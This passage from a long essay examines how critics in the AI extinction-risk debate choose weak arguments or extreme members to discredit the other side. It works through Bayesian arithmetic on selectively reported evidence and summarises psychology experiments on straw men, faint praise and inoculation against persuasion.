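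None of these studies asked about AI, but the basic error probably carries over to the AI debate, because people judge a group by the examples they can remember, and most readers know far fewer AI researchers than Republicans or Democrats. A researcher could test this cheaply by asking worried people to guess how many experts believe an off switch would work, and sceptics to guess how many put the chance of disaster at 90%. The true figures would be less certain than in politics, because only one AI researcher in ten answers surveys of expert opinion.

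The finding about prolific accounts fits this debate less well. Toxicity is about manner, and someone can be certain of doom and still polite, as Soares usually is. The people who represent the extremes in this debate also seldom came to do so by posting a lot. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a bestseller, and the man accused of attacking Altman's home had posted little on PauseAI's server before his arrest made him famous.

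### Jacob Coxon

A single thread made Coxon the best-known worried researcher of September 2026. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) says he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first large stage of training a model. He warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

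More senior people had already given similar warnings. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's 2024 post on leaving OpenAI had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 post on leaving Anthropic had about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Hinton had left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

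Lichtenberg thinks the timing was right, because most Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year and were ready to hear bad news about the industry. He also describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which repeating a claim makes it seem more plausible, which leads people to repeat it more. He points out that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's reach is no evidence that he is more credible than Hinton.

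Both explanations are reasonable, but a third is that Coxon's message may have travelled further partly because it was more frightening. Lichtenberg understates this difference when he calls Leike's post "nearly identical". In the lines he quotes, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril", while Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone, and gave a date. Since the three men posted different words at different times, we can't tell from the view counts which cause mattered most. The counts also don't measure how many people agreed, and Lichtenberg at one point treats views as accounts when he writes "over 100 million accounts".

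Neither camp chose Coxon as its spokesman. He became well known because people shared his thread and reporters covered it, so sceptical columnists responded to him. The same process shaped coverage of his colleagues' support. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him and put the risk at more than 10% within a decade. The summary at the top of L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to a 10% chance "this decade", which combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's much earlier date. The number is easier to remember than Hubinger's other statement that "the risk from present models is low", which Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported.

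Some coverage included stronger voices. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quoted Soares saying that everyone's death is the most likely outcome, which puts him well inside the most worried quarter of AI Impacts' respondents. It also quoted a far better sceptic than the one who wants to pull the plug. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, argued that an AI could not easily make a lethal virus because the parts have to come together in the right order and at the right temperature.

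About half of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey would agree with Coxon that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, if "could" means a chance of at least 10%. His date, the end of the decade, is much less typical. The researchers' median estimate for when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, twelve years later. But they answered in late 2024, and Coxon was talking about the people building AI, whom the survey probably undercounts. Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported his account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". But they chose to post their agreement, and colleagues who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to post.

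## What a weak argument or an extreme member should do to a reader's beliefs

Surveys can show how common an argument is, but most readers who meet a poor argument or an alarming person have no survey to consult and must still decide how far to change their minds. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, they should compare how likely they were to see this argument if the side's case is strong with how likely they were to see it if the case is weak. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. When it is close to 1, readers should barely change their beliefs, however foolish the argument is.

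### Why a larger side looks worse

Suppose a side has *n* arguments, each with a strength between 0 (worthless) and 1 (decisive), with all strengths equally likely and independent of one another. The *n* strengths divide the line from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 gaps, which are equal on average, so the weakest argument has an expected strength of 1/(*n* + 1) and the strongest *n*/(*n* + 1).

| Number of arguments | Expected strength of the weakest | Expected strength of the strongest | Chance that at least one is below 0.1 |
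|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 41% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 88% |

The side with 20 arguments should do better in a fair debate, because its best argument is stronger and it has more good ones. But if opponents quote only each side's weakest argument, it will look worse than the side with five. This can happen even when the larger side's arguments are better on average. If its 20 strengths fall between 0.1 and 1, their average is 0.55, but the weakest is expected to be about 0.14, compared with 0.17 for the smaller side's weakest.

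As a position becomes more popular, more people argue for it, and they usually produce more bad arguments. The Politico poll showed that many people now fear AI will destroy humanity, so somebody will give almost any bad reason for that fear. The effect is smaller than the table suggests if supporters mostly copy each other, since 20 articles may contain only three different arguments.

### How far one poor argument should move a reader

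Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the sceptics' case is strong, meaning that their best arguments are good, and then reads an article refuting "just unplug it". Even a strong case attracts some bad arguments, so a critic who looks for one will nearly always find it. If the chance of finding one is 0.95 when the case is strong and 1 when it is weak, the reader's new probability that the case is strong is 0.95/(0.95 + 1), or about 49%.

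If the reader instead takes "just unplug it" for the sceptics' best argument, the calculation changes. A strong case would rarely have such a poor best argument, so the chance of seeing this is perhaps 0.05 if the case is strong and 0.6 if it is weak. The probability that the case is strong is then 0.05/(0.05 + 0.6), or about 8%. The article is the same in both cases, so the 41-point difference comes entirely from what the reader assumes about how the critic chose the argument.

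Readers seldom know how a critic chose an argument. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the critic picked the worst argument and a 20% chance that the critic picked the best. The reader should weight the two sets of numbers by those chances. The chance of seeing a weak argument is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77 if the case is strong and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 if it is weak, so the reader's confidence that the case is strong should fall from 50% to about 46%.

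That is higher than the 41% one would get by averaging 49% and 8% with the same weights. A critic looking for the worst argument would probably present a poor one, so seeing one raises the reader's confidence, from 80% to 92%, that the critic was looking for the worst. Readers who were less sure of this at first should lower their belief further, to 38% if they were 50% sure and to 25% if they were 20% sure.

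These inputs are illustrative, and a reader may dispute them. The 0.95 assumes a side with many arguments. If a strong side had only five arguments, a critic might find one this bad about 41% of the time, as in the table, and the reader's confidence in that side would fall to 29%. A bad argument from a small group of careful people is therefore stronger evidence against them than the same argument from a crowd.

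### The speaker's rule for choosing

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky describes a coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one, with the two biases equally likely. He flips it ten times and says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. He writes that the chance that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how he chose which flips to report.

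Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands heads one-third of the time. A man flips it ten times and truthfully names three flips that landed heads. If he had decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever they showed, the chance that the coin favors heads is 89%. If he reports three heads whenever he can find three, it is 59%. If he reports every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the chance is 6%. His statement is the same in all three cases, so a listener has to consider how a speaker chooses what to report as well as the fact reported.

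A critic who searches for a weak argument is like someone who looks through a series of coin flips and reports three heads in a row whenever he can find them. His report tells the listener a little, because the search could have failed, but much less than a report on flips chosen in advance.

### Faint praise

Psychologists have studied how people respond when a supporter, rather than an opponent, makes a weak argument. If a maths teacher writes a reference for a pupil who wants to study mathematics, and says only that he is punctual and polite, the reader will probably think less of the pupil, although both remarks are favourable. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, explain this as an inference from what the teacher left out.

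A teacher writing a reference for a pupil can say that he is good at maths, say that he isn't, or leave maths out. Leaving it out is evidence against him if the teacher would be more likely to do so for a poor mathematician than for a good one. Suppose the teacher would leave maths out 10% of the time for a good mathematician and 80% of the time for a poor one. A reader who was 50% confident that the pupil is good at maths should drop to 11% when the reference doesn't mention it. A tutor who barely knows the pupil might leave maths out 90% of the time in either case, and then the reader should stay at 50%.

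In their earlier *Damned by Faint Praise* (2009), Harris, Corner and Hahn tested this on 95 undergraduates at Cardiff University. The students read a fictional applicant's form to study mathematics at Newcastle University and rated, from 0 to 100, whether he should be accepted. Some then read a remark by his maths teacher that he was punctual and always did his best to look smart, and their ratings fell. Others read the same remark from a tutor who met him once a term, and their ratings did not change reliably. A third group first read the teacher's strong endorsement of his mathematical ability, and their ratings rose when they then read about his punctuality.

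The evidence that the referee's knowledge matters is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The difference between the teacher and the tutor only just passed a one-tailed test, which is a lenient standard. The students also estimated how often such a referee would mention James's ability. Of the 62 who had read only the weak remark and gave estimates, 58 gave estimates that implied silence about his ability should count against him. Those 58 must include nearly everyone in the tutor group, yet that group's ratings did not reliably fall. Across the 62 students, the ratings that the theory predicted from their estimates correlated at 0.43 with their actual ratings, so the predictions explained less than a fifth of the variation.

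Harris and colleagues point out that the inference doesn't work when the source knows nothing about the subject or prefers to report bad things, as a hostile critic does. PauseAI's page of rebuttals doesn't mention Narayanan and Kapoor, but a campaigner has little reason to include the other side's best work, so the omission is almost no evidence that sceptics have nothing better.

### The Stick Contest

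In psychology, the weak evidence effect occurs when a weak argument for a conclusion makes people believe that conclusion less. For example, a prosecutor who calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence may make a juror more inclined to acquit. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, asked whether the effect depends on what the listener expects the speaker to do.

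In one game, five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, are hidden from a judge. Two contestants can see the sticks, and each reveals one. One contestant wins a reward if the judge decides that the average length is above five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is below. The judge knows the rules and each contestant's goal.

Suppose each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches from one to nine. Before seeing any sticks, the judge should put the chance that the average is above five at about 47%, with a 7% chance that it is exactly five. If a stick revealed at random measures six inches, the chance that the average is above five rises to about 54%. But if the contestant who wants a high average reveals a six-inch stick because it is the longest, none of the others can be longer, and the chance falls to about 3%.

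Barnett and colleagues analysed 723 people recruited online. Each first saw an example set of sticks and predicted which one each contestant would show. About two thirds expected the stick that best supported the contestant's case. Everyone then played the judge and marked a belief on a slider from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. After weak evidence, such as a six-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer", those who had expected the strongest stick averaged 34.7, so the evidence had backfired, while the others averaged 50.1.

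People chose their own expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they were thinking. The researchers used attention checks to reduce this problem, but they acknowledge that training people to expect different speakers would support firmer causal conclusions. They also compared their model with an older one, in which people hold an advocate's case to a minimum standard and lose confidence when it falls short. Their model scored slightly better, but the difference was smaller than the uncertainty in either score. The experiment is better evidence that expectations and backfiring go together than that people reason exactly as the model describes.

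In terms of the game, a reader misled by a weak man in the AI debate treats the argument as a stick that the sceptics or the worried camp chose to reveal, when their opponent chose it. Experiments on straw men also test whether people who hear one resist better arguments later, which is a different question from how much they should change their beliefs.

### An opponent's worst find is a lower limit

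An advocate's best argument sets an upper limit on the strength of the others, as Gwern Branwen, who writes about statistics and psychology online, argues in his notes *Biased information as anti-information* (Gwern, 2012). If an advocate shows you the best of five arguments and its strength is 0.6, the other four lie between 0 and 0.6 and average about 0.3.

When an opponent picks the worst argument, its strength is a lower limit on the strength of the others. If argument strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a critic shows you the worst of five, with a strength of 0.3, the other four lie between 0.3 and 1. You would now expect those four to average about 0.65, up from 0.5 before the critic spoke. So if a critic searches hard for a terrible argument and finds only a mediocre one, that is evidence in favor of the side under attack.

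Gwern reprints a more realistic calculation by a participant in an online chat. Arguments for a true claim have an average quality of 1.05 and arguments for a false one 0.95, both with a spread of 0.2. An advocate has ten arguments and presents the best four, which score 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07. All four are above average even for a true claim, but together they are evidence against the advocate's claim, with a likelihood ratio of 0.40. If the advocate had only six arguments to choose from, the same four scores would favour the claim, with a ratio of 1.29.

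The four scores by themselves favour the claim by about 2.3 to 1. But each argument the advocate left out must have scored below 1.07, which is more likely if the claim is false, so each omission multiplies the ratio by about 0.74. The ratio is still above 1 after two omissions but falls to 0.40 after six.

The same calculation works in reverse for a critic who presents the worst four of ten arguments. If those four score 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93, all below average even for a false claim, the other six must score above 0.93. The ratio is then about 2.5 in favour of the claim. If those four were the only arguments, the ratio would be 0.43, which is evidence against the claim.

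This result depends on the critic knowing all ten arguments and which are worst. Real critics often know only a few, and may pick the easiest to mock. A reader who can't tell how widely a critic searched has no good reason to raise their opinion of the other side, and only a weak reason to lower it.

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky warns against using a speaker's selection of evidence as an excuse to dismiss every unwelcome argument. People who care enough to be annoyed by an argument probably already know their own side's best points, so they can't assume that the speaker is hiding better ones. A sceptic who has read Thorstad still has to answer a good argument from Yudkowsky, even though Yudkowsky chose it.

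### One extreme member

The calculation is simpler for extreme members than for weak arguments, because people can be counted. Suppose a reader is undecided whether 1 in 100,000 members of a group is violent or 1 in 10,000, and then learns that the group has at least one violent member. If each of *N* members has a chance *p* of being violent, the chance that none is violent is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one is violent is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

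| Members | Chance of at least one, if 1 in 100,000 | Chance of at least one, if 1 in 10,000 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4.9% | 39.3% | 8.1 |
| 50,000 | 39.3% | 99.3% | 2.5 |
| 500,000 | 99.3% | almost 100% | 1.01 |

A reader who initially thought the higher rate 50% likely should now think it 89% likely for the smallest group and 72% likely for the middle one. For the largest, the reader should stay at 50%, because a group of half a million would almost certainly contain such a person at either rate.

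Finding more examples may add little evidence. The group of 500,000 would have about five violent members at the lower rate and about 50 at the higher rate. If a journalist searches and finds five, the likelihood ratio in favor of the higher rate is only about 1.8, because a group with the lower rate would have at least five to find 56% of the time. A complete count would easily distinguish the two rates, but a list of shocking people doesn't show how many the writer failed to find, or whether the writer stopped looking after five.

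The answer also depends on which group the reader has in mind. The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home was a member of a chat server, a reader of Stop AI's forum and one of the many millions of people who fear AI. His case could be useful evidence about a small server, but it is almost no evidence about the millions. Critics have an interest in naming the smaller group and defenders in naming the larger one, so a reader should ask how well the evidence connects the person to the group and how big that group is.

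### Foolish believers and true beliefs

Even an exact count of the violent or foolish people in a group would not show whether the group's beliefs are true. The usual reference for this point is Yudkowsky's essay "Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence" (December 2007). According to a summary reposted in *Seq Rerun Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, he argued that even the strongest idea will attract weak advocates, so beating them proves nothing.

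Foolish people are about as likely to hold a belief whether it is true or false, so finding some who do gives a likelihood ratio near 1. In a later essay for Cato, he wrote that embarrassing believers in flying saucers are no evidence against aliens, unless aliens would suppress flying-saucer cults. The LessWrong post *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* quotes this essay.

The LessWrong post accepts that nobody should dismiss an idea because a few of its supporters are stupid, but argues that Yudkowsky went too far. Its example is two respected Mormon archaeologists. One says that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, and the other that Zulus descend from Australian aborigines. The claims sound equally odd, but Mormons already have a religious reason to believe the one about Native Americans, so an archaeologist's support for the claim about Zulus is stronger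 evidence that it is true. If a reader then learned that many Mormons also had religious reasons to believe the claim about Zulus, that support would no longer be stronger evidence.

Suppose the reader first gave the Zulu claim a 1% chance, and thought a respected archaeologist ten times as likely to make it if it were true as if it were false. Her paper would raise the chance to about 9%. If learning about the religious motive cut that ratio from 10 to 1.5, the chance would fall to about 1.5%. According to the post, foolish support can cancel testimony in this way but can never bring an idea below its starting probability.

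Cegłowski's charge that AI risk is a religion could be a reason to give less weight to people's fear of AI. People have predicted the end of the world in every period, so a frightened person's sense that the end is near is weak evidence that it is. Readers should also give less weight to reassurances from executives whose companies sell AI, because they have a motive to call it safe whether or not it is. Neither point weakens an argument that readers can check without trusting the speaker, such as Yudkowsky's about a machine with a thousand goals.

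### When a weak showing counts

An advocate's poor performance is informative once the advocate has finished. In a discussion with readers under *What Evidence Filtered Evidence*, Yudkowsky imagined a clever arguer paid to convince you that a box contains a diamond. He said your confidence should rise as the arguer adds points, then drop sharply at the word "Therefore", because no more points are coming. A reader imagined lightning striking the arguer just after he had said what he meant to prove. In that case your confidence should stay very close to where it began. A ten-second clip from an interview is more like the second case, because an editor cut the speaker off.

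A reader who asks a side for its best case and gets a complete but feeble answer from a capable person can reasonably lower their belief that the case is strong from 50% to about 8%. The person's ability matters because, as a commenter in the same discussion asked, a feeble argument might mean either that no good one exists or only that the speaker couldn't find it. If there is a 30% chance that the speaker missed the best argument or simplified it for the audience, and such speakers offer a poor argument 60% of the time whether the case is strong or weak, the reader's belief should fall only to about 26%.

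Neither camp has an official representative. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a book to make the most pessimistic case, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a long essay to make one sceptical case. If the book's reasoning turned out to be poor, that would count heavily against Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty, but much less against Hinton's lower estimate, which doesn't depend on all of their premises.

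A fair sample of the arguments for a case is informative even if it leaves out the best advocate. Suppose 30% of the arguments for a strong case are poor, compared with 80% for a weak one. The chance that five arguments drawn at random from a large collection are all poor is about 0.2% if the case is strong and 33% if it is weak, so this result is about 135 times as likely if the case is weak. Five poor arguments that a critic picked out of a hundred are almost no evidence that the case is weak, because even a strong case would have about 30 to choose from.

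Weak evidence can also count against a claim, if people who wanted to support it searched thoroughly and found nothing better. Chikina and Pegden (2022), in *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence*, imagine villagers who wonder which legendary animals live in a nearby forest. Their museum has clear photographs of some animals, only blurry photographs of others, and none of the rest. The animals with no photographs may not have interested anyone. People were clearly interested in the animals with many blurry photographs but never got a clear one, so those animals are less likely to exist than the ones with no photographs.

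Chikina and Pegden give error rates for weak and strong studies. A weak study succeeds 20% of the time if the claim is true and 5% if it is false. A strong study succeeds 90% of the time if the claim is true and 1% if it is false. Suppose journals publish only successes, and a reader sees one weak success but knows that somebody also tried a strong study. The weak success favours the claim by 4 to 1, but the missing strong success counts against it by about 10 to 1. Together they lower the reader's belief in the claim from 50% to about 29%.

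Usually readers don't know how many studies people tried, and have to guess from the number of weak ones in print. The paper proves that if readers are uncertain enough about how much interest a claim has attracted, each additional weak success should make them *less* confident in it. With these error rates, the variance in interest must be at least about 3.5 times the mean. (The paper gives 3.7, because its printed sum uses a success rate of 0.4 where the text has 0.2.)

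In the AI debate, a lack of better evidence counts much against a side only if people wanted that evidence and could have got it easily enough. Few sceptics have wanted to fill the gap that Swoboda and colleagues found in the scholarly literature, so the gap counts only a little against them. The worried camp has had motivated researchers for two decades, so a sceptic could reasonably ask why it doesn't have stronger evidence. Part of the reason is that nobody can observe a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. But if researchers looked hard for power-seeking in ever more capable systems and kept finding only faint signs of it, that would be a reason to worry less.

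## Do audiences get misled? The experiments

Researchers have tested how people respond when a speaker distorts an opponent's view, but nobody seems to have published an experiment on weak-manning in the AI debate. The closest studies concern straw men in arguments about elections, charities and family life. Other researchers have studied whether people who hear a weak attack refuted resist a stronger one later.

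### Does a straw man persuade?

George Bizer, Shirel Kozak and Leigh Ann Holterman published two experiments in *The persuasiveness of the straw man rhetorical technique* (2009). According to Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, participants read statements by two fictitious candidates for public office and said which one they preferred. For some participants, one of the statements included a straw man. The researchers told some participants that the candidate was running in their own state and others that the state was a distant one. Across the whole sample, the straw man did not affect preferences. It helped the candidate only when the state was distant and the result mattered little to the reader.

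In the same research, people who like to reach an opinion quickly were more persuaded by the straw man than people who don't. Later researchers have reported this result in opposite directions, but Younis's version fits Bizer and colleagues' explanation that a straw man works best on people who aren't reading carefully. Many readers of opinion columns about AI don't read carefully, and they may not plan to read anything else on the subject.

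Ramy Younis, who studies argumentation at the University of Fribourg, then ran three experiments of his own with 200 online participants each. They read six conversations about which of two charities deserved a donation. Speaker A gave two reasons for one charity, and speaker B gave a reason for the other. Before giving it, B restated A's case accurately, distorted it or didn't mention it. B's own reason was worded identically in all three versions. Another 81 people had already rated the restatements for accuracy from 1 to 7. The distorted ones averaged 2.5 and the accurate ones 4.9, so people could tell them apart when asked to judge accuracy.

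| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | B didn't mention A's case | B restated it accurately | B distorted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is trustworthy | 4.72 | 4.76 | 4.37 |
| B's reply is reasonable | 4.75 | 4.82 | 4.08 |
| B's argument is persuasive | 4.12 | 4.29 | 4.15 |
| Would give to B's charity | 3.57 | 3.68 | 3.69 |

Compared with not mentioning A's case, distorting it made B seem less trustworthy by about 0.3 standard deviations and less reasonable by about 0.5. But B was no less persuasive, and the small differences in the last two rows could easily be chance. Younis suggests that participants judged how fairly B behaved separately from how good B's reason was. The experiment can't rule out a modest effect on persuasion, because the true value of the 0.03 difference in the third row could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to +0.3.

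The design is a poor guide to weak-manning for two reasons. Participants could compare A's own words with B's version, which readers of a hostile column about AI sceptics usually can't do. B also restated A's case without attacking it, so participants never saw anyone refute the straw man.

The missing attack may matter a lot. Younis cites earlier research in which speakers who raised and refuted opposing arguments were more credible and persuasive than speakers who ignored them. A weak man looks like this kind of refutation to anyone who doesn't know the better arguments. A writer who accurately quotes "we can always just turn it off" and answers it well may therefore gain trust for having considered the other side, while a writer who distorts the quotation risks losing trust.

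### Do people notice?

Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019, *Journal of Pragmatics*) ran three experiments in French on what makes a straw man acceptable. They asked participants whether a reply was proportionate and coherent and whether they agreed with the speaker. They took low ratings as a sign that participants had sensed the distortion, even if they couldn't name it.

Participants accepted a straw man more readily when it distorted one supporting argument than when it distorted the opponent's main claim. The researchers reason that people can reject a single argument and still share the conclusion, so less seems to be at stake. Participants were also more accepting when the wording stayed close to the original. For example, when one speaker said that having a child means a lot of financial charges, they more readily accepted a reply that treated this as "financial ruin" than one that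 treated him as thinking it was only about money. The French word *puisque* ("since") made people less accepting, perhaps because it signals that the speaker is attributing the next words to somebody else.

These results suggest that people would find a weak man harder to notice than most straw men, because it targets a supporting argument, which can be quoted exactly. But the researchers didn't test weak men, and their measure doesn't separate noticing a distortion from disliking a reply for other reasons.

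In *Fallacies and biases*, Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024) asked people directly about their reasons. They recruited 20 left-leaning people, aged 21 to 34 and interested in politics, through personal contacts. Each read 30 short political exchanges. In 20 of them, the second speaker used a straw man that changed the scope of the first speaker's claim. In one of these, the first speaker wanted to do more for refugees fleeing war, and the second replied that the country can't let in "anyone and everyone". A sceptic who turns "AI could kill everyone" into "AI will kill everyone" makes the same kind of change.

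The researchers told participants to ignore their own opinions and rate the quality of each argument from 1 to 10. Replies containing a straw man scored 0.85 points lower on average than the others. But left-wing replies scored 3.66 points higher than right-wing ones, so agreement with a reply affected its score about four times as much as its fairness did. In interviews afterwards, participants mentioned the straw man less than half the time. They were no more likely to point it out in an argument they disagreed with, even though doing so would have helped them justify a low score.

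The study is small, and the replies with straw men covered different topics from those without, so something other than the straw man may explain the 0.85 points. Still, people who dislike a reply without knowing why can't correct the impression it gave them of the other side. Seremeta and colleagues also tested participants' memory of what the first speaker had said. Participants made more mistakes when a question used the distorted version, but that may be because people find it harder to reject a false statement than to confirm a true one.

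Oswald and Lewiński (2014), in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, explain why a careful person might miss a distortion. They draw on research suggesting that listeners constantly check, mostly unconsciously, whether a speaker is trustworthy and whether the message is consistent. They also adopt the argumentation theorist Sally Jackson's idea that people stop examining a claim when further thought would take more effort than they think the issue deserves. These habits usually serve people well, but a weak man would pass both checks because the quotation is real and the refutation makes sense. To catch it, a reader would have to ask what the writer left out, and someone with little interest in AI has little reason to make that effort.

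### Inoculation

An unfair reply might also affect how people respond to a better argument later. In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people can become resistant to persuasion much as a vaccine makes them resistant to disease.

McGuire studied beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He expected these beliefs to be easy to overturn because people had never had to defend them. Hearing a weak attack and its refutation should show people that the belief needs defending and give them some practice defending it, without changing their minds.

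McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested this in *The relative efficacy of various types of prior belief-defense in producing immunity against persuasion* (1961). On a 15-point scale, belief averaged about 12.6 among people who faced no attack and 6.6 among people who read a strong attack with no preparation. Among people who prepared before the attack, belief averaged 7.4 if they had read arguments supporting it and 10.3 if they had read arguments against it along with refutations. The refutations prevented about 60% of the drop, and the supporting arguments prevented about 13%.

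John Banas and Stephen Rains combined 54 tests of the idea in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (2010). Inoculated people resisted a later attack better than people who had no preparation, by 0.43 standard deviations, so the average inoculated person held out better than about two thirds of the unprepared group. The advantage over people who had read only supporting arguments was 0.22 standard deviations. Banas and Rains found no reliable difference between refuting the same arguments people would meet later and refuting different ones. If that is right, an article that answers one poor argument can make people resist arguments it never mentions.

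### The cowpox of doubt

Scott Alexander applied the idea to public debate in "The Cowpox of Doubt", a 2014 post on Slate Star Codex. Cowpox is a mild disease that protects people from smallpox. Alexander complained about people who like to refute moon-landing hoaxers and homeopaths. He feared that people who watch many silly challenges to accepted opinion fail will conclude that false beliefs are always obvious and that they are in no danger of holding one. They would then be immune to good challenges as well.

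The result about different arguments supports him. Someone who already thinks AI extinction is nonsense may well become harder to persuade with the argument about power-seeking after reading columns that refute the idea that AI will hate us. Someone who already fears AI may resist Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments more after reading several refutations of "just unplug it".

But inoculation studies usually begin with a belief people already hold and warn them that someone is about to attack it. Many readers of articles about AI risk have no settled belief to protect, and the articles seldom warn of a later attack. The missing warning may not matter much, since Banas and Rains did not find that people who felt more threatened resisted better. The lack of a settled belief is a bigger problem for applying the studies. These readers could still be misled, but probably in the way the previous section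 described, by taking the refuted argument for the other side's best.

Alexander's conjecture is also broader than these experiments, in which the weak and strong arguments attacked the same belief. He thought that hearing about moon hoaxes could affect how people respond to doubts about something else entirely. Research on misinformation comes closer to testing this, because it often teaches people to recognise misleading techniques in general. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments with online games that do this. They found that, much as Alexander feared, players became more likely to call any news item false, including true ones, and no better at telling the two apart. But Almog Simchon and colleagues pooled more experiments in 2025 and found that inoculated people did get better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without becoming more suspicious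 of everything. News items are also a poor substitute for arguments, because a reader can test an argument by thinking about it.

Alexander's conjecture is therefore plausible for readers who have already taken a side and then meet a better argument on the same question. Nobody has shown that it holds for undecided readers, or that it carries over from one subject to another.

Weak-manning could also harm the person who does it. A reader who discovers that an author left out Thorstad or Hinton may stop trusting that author. Younis suggests that speakers who distort an opponent's case might lose their audience's trust, making their later arguments less persuasive. He couldn't test this because his participants gave their ratings straight after each conversation.

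### What an experiment on AI risk would need

AI Impacts, which ran the surveys of AI researchers, has also asked members of the public to rate arguments that AI is an existential risk. Worried writers can use the ratings to see which arguments people find convincing, and sceptics to see which ones most need an answer. But the study doesn't test what happens when people first hear a caricature from an opponent, which is what worries both camps.

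A direct test could randomly assign people to read one of three articles of equal length:

- an article about something unrelated;
- an article that accurately quotes "we can always just turn it off", refutes it and concludes that sceptics have no serious case;
- the same refutation, ending instead with the statement that careful sceptics rely on other arguments.

Everyone would then read a good sceptical argument, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's. Participants would estimate the danger at the start and after each text. If the second article misleads people, its readers should think worse of the sceptics' case than readers of the third, even though both groups saw the same refutation. If Alexander is right, the second article's readers should also change their minds less than the first group after reading the good argument.

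The third group would help explain any such resistance. If its members also changed their minds less than the first group, then refuting a weak argument makes people resist a good one even when the writer is honest about what the refutation shows. A writer could then pass the fairness test suggested earlier, which asks whether the conclusion goes beyond the argument refuted, and still cause that harm. If only the second group resisted, a single sentence would be enough to prevent the resistance.

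Researchers should run the same experiment in reverse, with an article refuting the claim that AI is certain to kill everyone, followed by the case for a 10% risk. They should also record what participants believed beforehand and include enough undecided people to analyse separately, because inoculation research is less informative about them.

Estimates of the danger alone wouldn't show whether people had formed a false picture of the other side. *The straw man effect* (2022) suggests a way to find out. It describes a game with rewards in which supporters and opponents of Barack Obama's health care law wrote down the most common arguments on each side. The researchers then used language-processing software to look for biases and blind spots in the answers. In the AI experiment, participants could be asked to write down the sceptics' best argument before reading the good one.

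Researchers should ask whether the first article was fair only at the end, or ask a separate group. Younis kept such questions out of his main experiments because they could change how people read or reveal what the researcher was looking for.

The researchers would need roughly 390 people in each group, or about 1,200 for each version of the experiment, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. That difference is about half the average inoculation effect. They could ask the same people again two weeks later to see whether the effect lasts.

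## How to rebuild the strong version from a hostile summary

Many people first meet a view in a hostile summary, an account written by someone who opposes it. A reader who wants to know what the other side really argues can recover much of it in five steps:

1. List every claim, name and date in the summary, and mark the opponents it doesn't name.
2. Look for what the critic concedes, passes over quickly or answers at unusual length.
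3. Find out whom the side itself puts forward, and read that person's most recent full statement.
4. Repair the weak argument with the fewest added premises that the side accepts.
5. Ask people who hold the view to check the result.

### Reading the summary

Suppose a columnist worried about AI risk writes that sceptics think a machine can't want anything. He quotes a professor's 2016 lecture and grants in half a sentence that chatbots do nothing until somebody gives them a task. He then spends six paragraphs on whether a company would notice if one of its systems began pursuing its own aims.

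The list for this article has one claim, one name, one date and one unnamed group, "sceptics". So the columnist has shown that one professor held the view ten years ago. He may have changed his mind since then, and the reader still has to find out whether anyone else holds it.

A concession in a hostile summary is more useful than the attack, because a hostile writer has little reason to grant a point unless he believes it. Suppose he would grant a point 30% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. A reader who thought the point 50% likely should raise that to about 86% after seeing him grant it. Amodei made a useful concession of this kind in his essay on the pessimists when he said that a more moderate version of their argument concerned him.

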